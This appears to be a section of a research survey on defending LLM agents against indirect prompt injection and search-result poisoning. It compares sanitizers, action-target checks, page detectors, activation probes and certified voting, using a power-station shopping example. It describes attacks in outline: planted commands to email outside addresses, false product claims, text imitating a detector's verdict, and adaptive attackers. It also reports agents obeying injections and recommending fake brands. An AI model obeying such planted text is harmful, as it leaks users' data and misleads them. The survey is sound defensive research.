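CommandSans handles this by checking who each instruction is for. In one of its training examples, an email tells its human recipient to mail in an application and make a payment, then tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements. Only the instruction to the assistant is labeled. By the same logic, the tagger should not flag the oven and battery instructions, or a forum reply that tells other campers to buy a bigger unit.

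The distinction is harder in formal writing, where orders often have no clear addressee. *PARSE* (2026), which presents a sanitizer for professional documents, suggests that a general tagger may wrongly delete phrases such as the legal "shall" or "management directs". This is a hypothesis, since nobody had tested CommandSans on such documents. Some pages, such as software documentation written for coding agents, also address AI systems for good reasons, and a tagger would remove the text the agent was looking for.

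PISanitizer deletes whatever text a model attends to when told to follow the page's instructions, regardless of who those instructions are for. It removed almost nothing from clean text in its main tests, but those texts were research papers, encyclopedia passages, government reports, news and code, which contain few instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that it would leave recipes or manuals intact.

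### Cleaning only when a page drives an action

Cleaning every page also spends most of its effort on harmless text. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, wait until the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file, and then measure what is driving it. A smaller model calculates how likely the proposed action Y is, given everything in the agent's context C. It repeats the calculation with one piece of the context, X, left out:

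influence(X) = [log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without X)] / (number of tokens in Y)

The system measures how much the user's request and each piece of outside content influence the agent's choice of action. If any outside piece has more influence than the request, a language model rewrites that piece, and the agent chooses its action again. Developers can also set a margin so that the system flags pieces with slightly less influence than the request.

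Suppose the power-station agent proposes an email that includes the outside address, and the smaller model assigns that email a probability of 0.5. Removing the user's request lowers the probability to 0.4, and removing the forum thread lowers it to 0.001, since the address appears nowhere else. Before dividing by length, the request's influence is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.2, and the thread's is log(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2. The system sends the thread to the cleaner and leaves the other 19 pages unchanged.

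Cleaning the thread at this point may be too late, because the agent has already read it and may have adopted the attacker's plan in its written reasoning. CausalArmor therefore also blanks out any reasoning that came after the flagged text. Without that step, attacks succeeded an average of 1.75% of the time instead of 0.29%.

Kim and colleagues compared this with their own run of PromptArmor, which cleans everything. Without attacks, AgentDojo tasks took the following time and had the following success rates:

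| Agent | Defense | Tasks completed | Time relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 |

Both defenses kept attack success below 1%. Selective cleaning avoids most of the extra time and about half of the task losses, but it still loses six or seven tasks in a hundred, which is noticeable. PromptArmor's 15-point drop is hard to reconcile with the tiny false-positive rate that Shi and colleagues reported. Kim and colleagues used a different cleaning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may explain much of the discrepancy.

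Sometimes the user wants the agent to act on a page's instructions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, which announces a rent increase. In the attack version, the notice also contains a planted request for a money transfer. High influence on the agent's action doesn't distinguish the planted request from the legitimate instructions, so the cleaner, which sees the user's request and the proposed action, has to tell them apart. In the run that Kim and colleagues describe, the cleaner removed the planted request and kept the rent increase, and the agent then looked up the scheduled rent payment.

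CausalArmor's trigger never fires for an agent that only writes reports, because searching and reading don't count as privileged actions. So a planted instruction to rank the Corvane first would stay in the text. A developer could add "deliver the report" to the list of privileged actions. But a report draws on its sources throughout, so outside pages would probably dominate many reports even without a planted instruction.

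### Checking the target separately

With all of these cleaners, one missed sentence could still lead the agent to send the user's email to a stranger. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) avoids relying on the cleaner by deciding separately where an action may go. Before the agent sends, shares or pays anything, fixed rules check the recipient or account. They accept a target that the user named. They also accept one that a read-only tool returned in a field reserved for identities, such as the sender of an email, unless it also appears in free text.

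In the command version of the forum thread, the outside address appears only in the body of a reply, so the rules block the email to that address even if the cleaner misses the planted sentence and the agent follows it. The rules allow an email sent only to the brother because his address comes from the user's contacts.

Such rules also block some actions the user wants, like sending a report to an address given in the meeting notes. A few extra rules allow common cases, and a local language model can approve certain other blocked actions. SPILLWAY's cleaner uses fixed rules to remove forged chat markers and text that addresses the agent about its task, and records what it removed. SPILLWAY never passes the local model a target that appears in the removed instructions. In a test without the cleaner, that model approved a payment to the attacker's account because the user had said "pay the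 bill".

Lim and colleagues tested the parts separately with a small open model, Qwen3 8B. The target check alone held attack success at zero in all four AgentDojo workplaces. Adding the cleaner raised utility under attack, by about 10 percentage points each in the Slack and travel workplaces, because the agent doesn't waste effort on planted instructions it never reads. So when the target check works, an instruction that the cleaner misses may keep the agent from finishing some useful work, but it won't cause the agent to leak an email.

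Across three models and 2,847 attacks, no action reached an attacker's target, and utility without attacks fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%. However, one of the cleaner's rules matches the standard wording that AgentDojo uses for its attacks, which makes this result less impressive. In a harder test using text from a model trained to write injections, attack success was still only 0.6%, but the agent completed just 26% of its tasks, compared with 13% when undefended.

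The cleaner can also delete legitimate text. When it finds a clause addressed to the agent, it deletes everything from there to the end of that tool result. In a forum thread, this would remove every honest reply below the seller's.

### The false claims stay in

The claim version of the seller's reply contains no instruction, so CommandSans has nothing to label and PISanitizer's model has nothing to obey. CausalArmor prompts its model to preserve facts relevant to the user's request when cleaning, and the 30-hour figure appears to be one. The email goes to the right person, so the recipient gives SPILLWAY no sign of an attack.

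Das and colleagues found a similar problem on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in emails, tables, news and code. CommandSans cut the attack success rate from 68.5% to 5.5% on questions about emails, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% on questions about code. On the code questions, the tagger correctly removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

SPILLWAY's cleaner does remove one kind of claim, a statement that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account number. Companies do change banks, so the rule will sometimes delete a true statement. But false notices are a common fraud, and a customer can confirm a real one by phone.

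A similar rule for product recalls would be a bad idea because it would delete real warnings about batteries that catch fire along with the seller's lie about the rival model. The cleaner could tell the two apart only by checking a source outside the page, such as the manufacturer's recall notices.

Cleaning can even make a false claim harder to spot. Suppose the seller's reply contains both the command and the 30-hour figure. A good cleaner deletes the command, which is the best evidence that the author is dishonest, and passes on the figure. The agent then reads what looks like an ordinary customer's experience. If the cleaner reported its deletions, the agent could distrust the rest of the reply or discard it.

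## Detecting and discarding suspect pages at retrieval

A retrieval-time filter that recognizes the seller's command discards the whole forum thread, including the 30-hour claim that a cleaner would have left in.

### From page to verdict

A detector scores some version of the page and flags the page if the score passes a threshold. The version may be raw HTML, extracted text, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. A screenshot leaves out hidden text but shows words inside images, which the other versions usually lack.

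*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) describes a detector for browser agents from Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity. Developers mark every tool that can return outside content. When one of these tools returns a page, the system splits the raw page into chunks and classifies them in parallel while the agent plans its next step. It ignores AI-written summaries of the page because a summary may omit the planted text. If any chunk looks malicious, the system withholds the whole page and gives the agent a short notice instead. Without the notice, the agent might retry the download as if it had failed. The notice doesn't describe the planted text, since a description could influence the agent too.

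Discarding a page over one chunk makes false alarms more likely on long pages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, estimated the effect for a combination of five text detectors, which wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. Their pages held 6.7 of these items on average. If the errors are independent, the share of clean pages that the combination flags is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%

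At the same rate, it would discard a clean forum thread with 40 replies 63% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on certain pages, which would lower both figures.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Most detectors are either small models trained on labeled examples or large general-purpose models that a developer prompts with a description of prompt injection. A trained classifier produces a numerical score, so the developer can adjust its threshold, while a prompted model usually returns only yes or no.

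Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues compared the two kinds on 14,719 web pages. They anonymized text from real websites, wrapped it in generated HTML and planted 11 types of attack in half the pages. Some attacks were in hidden parts of the code and others in rewritten visible text. Nearly every page, clean or not, also received harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, so a detector could not succeed by flagging everything hidden. They trained their own detector, BrowseSafe, on 11,039 pages and used the other 3,680 to compare it with more than 20 models and settings, including Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard 2.

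| Detector | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Typical time per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 15.9% | About 2% | Under 1 second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with long reasoning | 19.9% | About 6% | 23 to 36 seconds |
| GPT-5, with medium reasoning | 20.8% | About 6% | About 2 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 77.9% | About 0.4% | 0.2 seconds |

Claude Haiku 4.5 missed only 13% of attacks but flagged about 27% of clean pages. The false-positive rates here are calculated from the published precision and recall.

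BrowseSafe had an advantage because its training pages came from the same generator as the test pages. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it with the same training. They also retrained BrowseSafe with parts of the data left out and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. The score was 0.935 on unseen websites (against 0.905 normally), 0.863 on unseen types of attack, and 0.788 on attacks in unseen parts of the page.

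Every detector's accuracy depended on where the attack was placed in the page. They averaged about 91% accuracy on attacks in HTML comments and 75% on attacks written into visible paragraphs. The seller's reply is visible text, so it belongs to the harder group.

### Attacks from the live web

BrowseSafe used synthetic attacks, whereas *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly used real ones that a deployed browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. The new benchmark pairs each of its 38,675 attacked pages with the same page without the planted text, so learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks doesn't help a detector. To protect privacy, an AI model rewrote the rest of each page but left the planted text unchanged.

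GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score of the prompted models and missed 3 to 4% of attacks, but it flagged 14 to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4 to 5% of clean pages but missed roughly a fifth of attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small trained classifier, had a higher F1 score than any prompted model and flagged between 1.4% and 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the version of the page it read. Screening 1,000 pages with it costs about 18 cents, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

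All these figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. An existing classifier and a set of text patterns selected the candidate pages. Three large models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and a page needed four of the six votes to stay in the benchmark. The benchmark therefore excludes attacks subtle enough to fool most of those models.

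Chen and colleagues also gave the attacked pages to 15 of the models as part of an ordinary user task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged that instruction when asked only to look for one. As with PromptArmor, a separate detection step can therefore help even if it runs on the same model as the agent.

### Moving the threshold

Chen and colleagues published results for BrowseSafe-Guard at two thresholds, a standard one and a stricter one that keeps false alarms rare. They gave the F1 score and the false-positive rate f. Since the test set has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, the share of attacks caught, r, is

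r = F1 × (1 + f) / (2 − F1)

and the miss rate is 1 − r. Markdown, in the table below, is plain text with simple marks for headings and links.

| Version of the page | Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Standard | 1.35% | 2.1% |
| HTML | Strict | 0.83% | 2.8% |
| Markdown | Standard | 7.40% | 6.2% |
| Markdown | Strict | 0.88% | 16.5% |
| Accessibility tree | Standard | 5.77% | 8.1% |
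| Accessibility tree | Strict | 1.24% | 16.5% |

With 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean Markdown pages, the strict threshold keeps about 65 more clean pages but lets through about 103 more attacks. Whether that is a good trade depends largely on what could stop an attack later in the pipeline.

The detector is so accurate on HTML that the choice hardly matters, but that accuracy may be partly an artifact. HTML doesn't seem to be easier in general, since GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on all three versions. BrowseSafe-Guard may have learned to recognize some trace that the researchers' method of inserting text leaves in the code, and a reply typed into a forum's ordinary text box might not have that trace.

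Adjusting the threshold can't make a weak detector accurate. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's first Prompt Guard at its default threshold. It caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless inputs. *PIShield* (2025) plotted the same detector's errors across a range of thresholds, and at each one the miss rate, the false-positive rate or both were high.

### Planted text without an instruction

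Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 991 malicious pieces of text from published attacks on web agents. Two human annotators checked each piece, and 601 contained explicit instructions. The researchers also collected images and screenshots and tested 12 text and image detectors, including combinations. None of the trained detectors had seen attacks on web agents during training.

PromptArmor, used here only to detect attacks and not to remove them, was the best single text detector. It caught 96% of the explicit instructions in one set of web-page text, 92% of those in fake form fields and 40% of those in image captions. No detector caught more than 8% of the captions that contained no instruction, such as one that gives a false price for a product, and none caught any of the instruction-free form labels. The seller's claims about the Corvane also contain no instruction.

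Text detectors also missed some explicit instructions. Together, they caught only 1.4% of the text in malicious pop-ups, which mix a short instruction with ordinary advertising words. GPT-4o caught 75% of the same attacks from screenshots, presumably because a pop-up looks out of place. It caught none of the screenshots in which the attacker had made pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

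In a further test, Liu, Wang and colleagues rewrote planted forum posts to remove the explicit instructions but keep the attacker's goal. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. PromptArmor was running on GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. *BrowseSafe++* doesn't show whether they do, because a page had to contain an instruction to be voted in.

### Results on other people's tests

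A detector's high score on one benchmark does not reliably predict its score on another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors at thresholds that let each flag 1% of harmless items. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, which places them in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included more than 1,000 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attacks in a third collection, but only as short prompts, which gave PIGuard no advantage when the same attacks appeared inside tool outputs.

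Horizon-Labs' detector did best on the two agent benchmarks, catching 82% of attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on the other. Its training data came in the form an agent would see and didn't overlap with any of the tests. Yet it caught only 38% of attacks on BIPIA. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form, and that developers should test them on their own agent's tool outputs. This seems right, though the thresholds were set using the test data, so detectors would do somewhat worse in real use.

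Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, used broader training data to address the problem, with about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms for email, social media and similar services. Many of the clean examples contain a harmless message where an attack might appear. The detector reads the HTML, the screenshot and the user's request, then writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It runs alongside the agent and finishes each step before the agent does, so it adds no delay.

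On unseen websites, the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version of WARD missed 0.4% of attacks and flagged about 0.9% of clean examples. It also caught every attack in four outside collections. BrowseSafe caught only 19% of the attacks in WARD's own test set, although some of them appear only in the screenshot, which BrowseSafe doesn't read. Prompted models did much better on that test set, with GPT-5.4 catching 92%.

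The researchers also ran WARD alongside agents doing harmless tasks in WebArena, a set of working website copies. With a GPT-4o agent, WARD flagged 0.26% of 7,605 steps and reduced task success by 0.4 percentage points. The two versions of an earlier detector, WebAgentGuard, flagged 7% and 13% of steps and reduced success by 6 and 8 points. WARD's rate is low, but WebArena has only a few sites, and the open web contains many more pages that could confuse a detector.

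### Attackers who revise their text

Like a cleaning model, a detector that reasons in words can be misled by text addressed to it. Cao and colleagues planted text that imitated a detector's "harmless" verdict. Before training on such attacks, the smaller WARD model caught as few as 35% of them in one collection. After that training, it caught all of them in every setting, including those with wordings it had not seen.

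They also had an AI attacker rewrite its text after each failure. With ten attempts per example, it got past WARD's two versions on 3.1% and 5.6% of examples. WARD had been trained against the same attack procedure, so this result is less surprising. Stronger evidence comes from a test with an independently developed attacker on 1,700 question-answering, summarization and coding examples. That attacker succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 92% of the time against PromptArmor.

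Chen and colleagues gave their attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, with detailed feedback on what the agent had done. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with or without BrowseSafe-Guard.

| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original text | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
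| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector slowed a persistent attacker but did not stop them, and it reduced utility by nearly seven points. Someone posting on a forum would normally get much less feedback, so the results for few attempts may be closer to ordinary conditions. WARD was not tested against this attacker, and its low rates might not hold over 64 attempts either.

In 14 cases, the attack succeeded even though BrowseSafe-Guard had blocked the page, sometimes because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. Discarding pages lets an attacker do this by getting a useful page blocked. If someone planted an obvious command in a thread full of complaints about the Corvane, a good filter would discard the complaints along with the command.

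### Reading the agent's activations

A third kind of detector looks inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A linear probe takes one such list, h, and computes

z = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labeled examples. It raises a flag when z is high. The probe is very cheap because the agent computes h anyway, but the developer needs access to the model's internals.

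An early version, *Get my drift?* (2024), compared a model's activations before and after it read outside text to detect a shift away from the user's task. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo runs with eight open models, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, to train probes to recognize when an agent had just read planted text. On attacks, tasks and agent instructions not used in training, the probes had an AUROC (the chance that a random attacked moment ranks above a random clean one) between 0.93 and 0.98. A probe on one small model also worked on records of what other models had read, so a developer could use it to screen text for a closed model.

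The scores stayed above 0.95 even for adaptive attacks that took over the agent, so the model's activations can clearly indicate an attack even when the model follows it. Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, so the page stays available. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success on one model from 47.2% to 2.9%.

However, a probe may learn something other than the attack. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) raised this problem with a case study of one agent that reads screenshots. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined six text agents. In the standard test, the clean examples are other moments from the same attacked runs, so they differ from the attacked ones in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. A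 simple formula using seven numbers about position and length, with no access to the model, scored 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run. Standard probes flagged 80% of these clean twins (the median over six models) and 98% of harmless messages in the attack's formatting. The probes still scored the attack above its clean twin 87% of the time, so they had learned some real signal. Adding both kinds of harmless example to the training data and using a better method to fit the probes cut these false alarm rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

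Results were mixed in applications that the probes had not seen in training. False alarms stayed low, at 6% and 10%, but at the default threshold the new probes caught only 58% of attacks that lacked the usual formatting. Flagging 17% of clean moments would also remove far too much if each flag discarded a page. Kale and Vishwanath intend the probes as a first filter that passes suspicious items to a slower check. They report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

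### Filters for document collections

Another group of filters comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds the passages most similar to a question and gives them to a model. The best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, plants passages in which some of the text gets the passage retrieved and the rest makes the model give a false answer. Five such passages per question are enough for a success rate above 90%, according to *TRIS* (2026). RAG filters check the wording of passages or their similarity to one another, so in principle they can catch a false claim that contains no command.

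One type of filter discards passages with unusual wording, on the assumption that planted text reads oddly. That assumption failed in the perplexity test on forum snippets.

The other type assumes that an attacker plants several similar passages. *TrustRAG* (2025) turns each retrieved passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar passages together. Planted passages aimed at the same question tend to form a tight group, which the filter removes. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) similarly discards passages that lie too close to the center of their group.

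The filter's assumption that planted passages resemble one another fails when there is only one. According to the *TrustRAG* analysis, a single planted passage sits among the clean ones, and the filter may then remove a group of clean passages because they are more alike. TrustRAG includes a check on shared word sequences to prevent this. But *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a comparison of several defenses, found that the filter often removed every retrieved passage, even when all were harmless. TrustRAG stopped most attacks, but in many settings its accuracy was more than 20% below that of an undefended system under no attack.

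Many honest web pages also repeat each other. A dozen shops may copy the same specification sheet for the Corvane's rival, and several newspapers may print the same agency report. A cluster filter could discard these pages and keep the seller's reply, which appears only once. But if the seller posted the same claim on ten forums, a cluster filter might be the only detector in this section with a good chance of detecting it.

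### What one page does not reveal

Without the user's request, a detector can't determine whether a page's instructions are part of the task. WARD receives the request for this reason, but the extra information doesn't always help. In Liu's tests, two prompted models given both the request and the tool output caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors given only the output. Another detector flagged more than twice as many harmless AgentDojo outputs when it received the request through an undocumented input as it did without the request.

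A page-level detector also classifies each page before the agent has read the rest. Suppose the forum thread arrives third and the hobbyist's 11-hour test, which contradicts it, arrives seventeenth. The contradiction is the best reason to doubt the thread, but it appears only after the detector has let the thread through.

Some harm arises only when the agent combines passages. BrowseSafe can miss an attack split between a page's footer and a script at the top, because it classifies each chunk separately. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues leave this problem to future research. Harm can also arise from combining separate pages, even if neither contains a command. For example, a safety agency's site might truthfully report a recall of every power station with a certain type of battery cell, while a seller's reply falsely says that a rival's model uses that cell. Neither page says that the rival's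 model was recalled, but an agent that reads both may well report that it was.

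## Keeping sources apart while the answer is composed

A page that gets past the filters joins the others in the model's input, where it can influence any part of the answer. Synthesis-time isolation limits this influence. Some methods only label outside text and rely on the model to treat it differently. Others have the model process each source separately, so that a planted page can't change how the model interprets the rest.

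### Labels, and models trained to respect them

The simplest label is a pair of delimiters. The developer tells the model that everything between two symbols is a document and that it should never obey instructions found there. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) extends the idea with datamarking, another form of spotlighting, which repeats a special symbol throughout the document so that every part of it carries the label.

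*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for email. Google's researchers inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of each message, and the system instructions warned the model about planted text. The model became less likely to follow planted instructions, and its summaries stayed mostly as good as before. But further experiments showed that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the words of an attack, which made the model less likely to recognize them as instructions, rather than by labeling the text. The researchers expected the method to work poorly in some languages.

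*The Attacker Moves Second* later reported that adaptive attackers beat spotlighting and one other prompt-based defense more than 95% of the time.

Three methods that first appeared in 2024 change the model itself. StruQ divides the input into a slot for instructions and a slot for data, and trains the model to carry out only what is in the instruction slot. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that follows a planted instruction. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything a tool returns.

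Training of this kind has probably helped frontier models withstand nearly all the fixed attacks in older benchmarks, but Kurakin and colleagues found that it has not made them safe against attackers who adapt. One reason may be that models classify text more by its style than by its label, as Ye and colleagues found. In a survey of research up to September 2026, Luo and colleagues describe a second failure that better training can't fix, in which the planted text contains no instruction.

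These methods also separate the pages only from the user, not from one another. All 20 pages in the power-station task get the same label, so the forum thread can still influence how the model reads the other 19.

### Reading each source alone

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a system called RobustRAG that keeps the pages apart until the model has answered from each one. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Free text is harder, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead:

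1. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default with one passage in each.
2. It asks the model the question once per group, and lets it reply "I don't know".
3. It sets aside the "I don't know" replies, which leaves n answers, and counts how many of them contain each keyword. A keyword counts only once per answer, however often it appears there.
4. It discards every keyword with a count below min(α × n, β), where α and β are settings.
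5. It gives the model the question and the surviving keywords, without any passages, and asks for a final answer.

For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. If the model draws an answer from each of the ten passages, a keyword needs to appear in only two answers to be kept, so two planted passages could get a false keyword through. Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one planted passage in ten. A developer who expects more planted passages can raise the settings, but this also removes true facts that few pages mention.

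Keywords lose too much of a longer text, so another version of RobustRAG combines the readings one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns it after reading each passage. One passage can add at most 1 to any total. If the top two totals are close, the system can use the token the model would have chosen without any sources.

Because one passage has so little influence, Xiang and colleagues can prove how bad an answer could get. Their certificate for a question is the highest score τ for which

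score(answer) ≥ τ, for every answer that k′ planted passages could produce

For a question with one right answer, τ is 1 if the attacker cannot change a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker may write anything in the planted passages and may know the question, the model and the whole algorithm.

### Two planted passages, then six

Majority voting shows most simply how the certificate works. Suppose the agent wants to know whether the Corvane or its rival runs a fridge for longer, and two of its ten passages come from the seller. Among the eight honest passages, six lead the model to name the rival, one leads it to name the Corvane, and one produces "I don't know". The result is safe if, among the honest answers,

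votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

Here the margin is 6 − 1 = 5, and k′ is 2. The seller can raise the Corvane's count to three at most, so the rival still wins six votes to three. This holds whether the planted passages contain commands or false claims, because the model reads the other passages without the planted ones in its context. Few defenses handle both versions of the seller's reply equally well.

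The guarantee can fail even with two planted passages. If the honest answers had split four to three in the rival's favor, the seller's two votes would have put the Corvane ahead five to four.

Now suppose that six of the ten passages come from the seller. All four honest passages favor the rival, but the seller's six outnumber them, so the Corvane wins by six votes to four. A better way of counting would not help, because the same ten votes could have come from six honest reviewers who preferred the Corvane and four pages planted by the rival's maker. Any rule based only on the votes must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

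This is why the guarantee needs a limit on planted passages. Even when the honest passages all agree, they must outnumber the planted ones, so the method can tolerate at most four planted passages out of ten. In the experiments, no question had a guarantee when five were planted. The real limit is often lower, because honest passages that don't address the question add no votes. If only the hobbyist has measured how long the Corvane runs a fridge, one planted page is enough to tie the vote.

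### What separate reading costs

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question set, and 50 requests for short biographies, using ten Google results for each. These are the results for Llama 2, a small model from 2023, with the voting version for multiple choice and the keyword version for the rest:

| Task | No defense, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed with one planted passage |
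|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers about recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, general knowledge | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG's guarantees are for the worst case, and an undefended system has none. Against two known types of attack, RobustRAG limited the attack success rate to 15% or less, while the rate for undefended systems was as high as 100%.

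Accuracy on short answers barely fell, but scores dropped almost ten points on biographies, which are more like research reports. With the token-by-token version, biography scores fell only 1.2 points, but the guarantee was weaker, at about 39. In tests with another small model, answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each reading covers only one passage.

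Computing the certificate requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so it only measures how often the method would be safe on a set of test questions. The power-station user can't use it to check whether her own report is safe.

Separate reading also prevents the agent from combining facts. The agent couldn't build a false recall out of a safety agency's notice and a seller's lie about battery cells, but it would also miss a real recall that it could find only by combining two genuine pages. Larger groups recover some of what separate reading loses. With three passages per group, the token-by-token version regained the seven points it had lost on one set of questions, but its guarantee weakened because one planted passage then spoils the reading of the two genuine passages grouped with it.

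### One author behind many pages

Xiang and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that a web search will return few planted passages, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That depends on how many other pages cover the topic. In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. When people asked for recommendations, several chatbots named it among their top choices.

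Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems will cite or recommend it. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a real GEO operation and traces its articles into the answers of AI search services. Such operators don't need their own websites, because they can publish through platforms that the services already trust. Ten pages at different addresses may therefore have one author, whom a majority vote would count ten times.

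False corroboration can take several forms. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests one in which an institution's brief, a forum thread and a news article all recommend the same product without mentioning one another, so no links reveal the connection. *EcoGEO* (2026) examines a page that looks like a buying guide and links to further pages about the product. An agent that follows those links to check the guide would find more pages by the same author. Luo and colleagues tested labels based on counts of sites instead of pages and found that this helps only a little, because an attacker needs just one more site to fake a second source.

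*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope as false evidence looks better supported. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, has 72,039 real web pages and three sets of 770 poisoned ones. Each set promotes the same invented brands with the same claims. In the first set, the claims typically appear as bare assertions in personal or community posts. The second set works them into guides, rankings and reviews, and the third adds apparent support such as certifications, test reports and customer ratings. None of the pages contains instructions.

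Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions with each set, once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning about poisoned pages. An AI judge scored how well each agent recognized the unreliable evidence, on a scale from 0 to 2. Without the warning, the average score fell from 1.02 with bare assertions to 0.33 with the best-supported claims. The warning raised the scores, but they still fell by about half a point from the first set to the third.

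The table gives the results with the warning, counting only runs in which the agent saw a poisoned page that named the brand:

| Form of the false claim | Agent recommended the fake brand | Agent found independent evidence | Agent dropped the brand after accepting it and then checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 28.6% | 17.1% | 9 of 11 runs |
| Part of a guide or review | 36.3% | 17.1% | 6 of 9 runs |
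| Apparent corroboration | 38.6% | 17.2% | 2 of 3 runs |

Without the warning, agents found independent evidence in only about 2% of runs. Bi and colleagues conclude that the warning increases checking but rarely leads to correction. Corrections were rare, but the last column suggests that this was mostly because checks were rare. Of the 23 runs in which an agent first accepted the brand and then found independent evidence, 17 ended without a recommendation. The last row has only three such runs, too few to tell whether apparent corroboration makes a check less effective.

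The definition of a check may also be too strict. The agent had to search for evidence about the brand and then open a page that it hadn't seen before and that wasn't planted. An agent that searched for an invented brand, found no independent coverage and became suspicious would not count, although that is a sensible way to catch a fake.

The averages combine agents with very different results. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the fake brand in 17% of runs with bare assertions and 33% of runs with apparent corroboration. The rates for Kimi-K3 were 11% and 19%. The warning hardly helped GPT-5.6-sol. When Bi and colleagues let two models reason before answering, the rate fell for both, by 9 to 20 percentage points.

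The same two models recommended fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly than when they got the full text of one set of search results. Yet they were not much better at recognizing the bad evidence. Perhaps they found more real products to recommend. If so, repeated searching would help a shopper choosing among many fitness trackers, but not someone asking about one obscure battery.

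### When one round chooses the next round's questions

RobustRAG's certificate covers only one question and one set of search results. In the example with two planted passages, the agent could safely conclude that the rival runs a fridge for longer, but the seller's reply might lead it to search for the rival's supposed recall.

Suppose search returns three of the seller's posts and seven honest pages about the rival. There was no recall, so the honest pages don't mention one, and the model answers "I don't know" for all seven. The seller wins by three votes to none with less than a third of the passages. The first certificate was correct, but the seller has steered the agent to a question that honest sources don't address.

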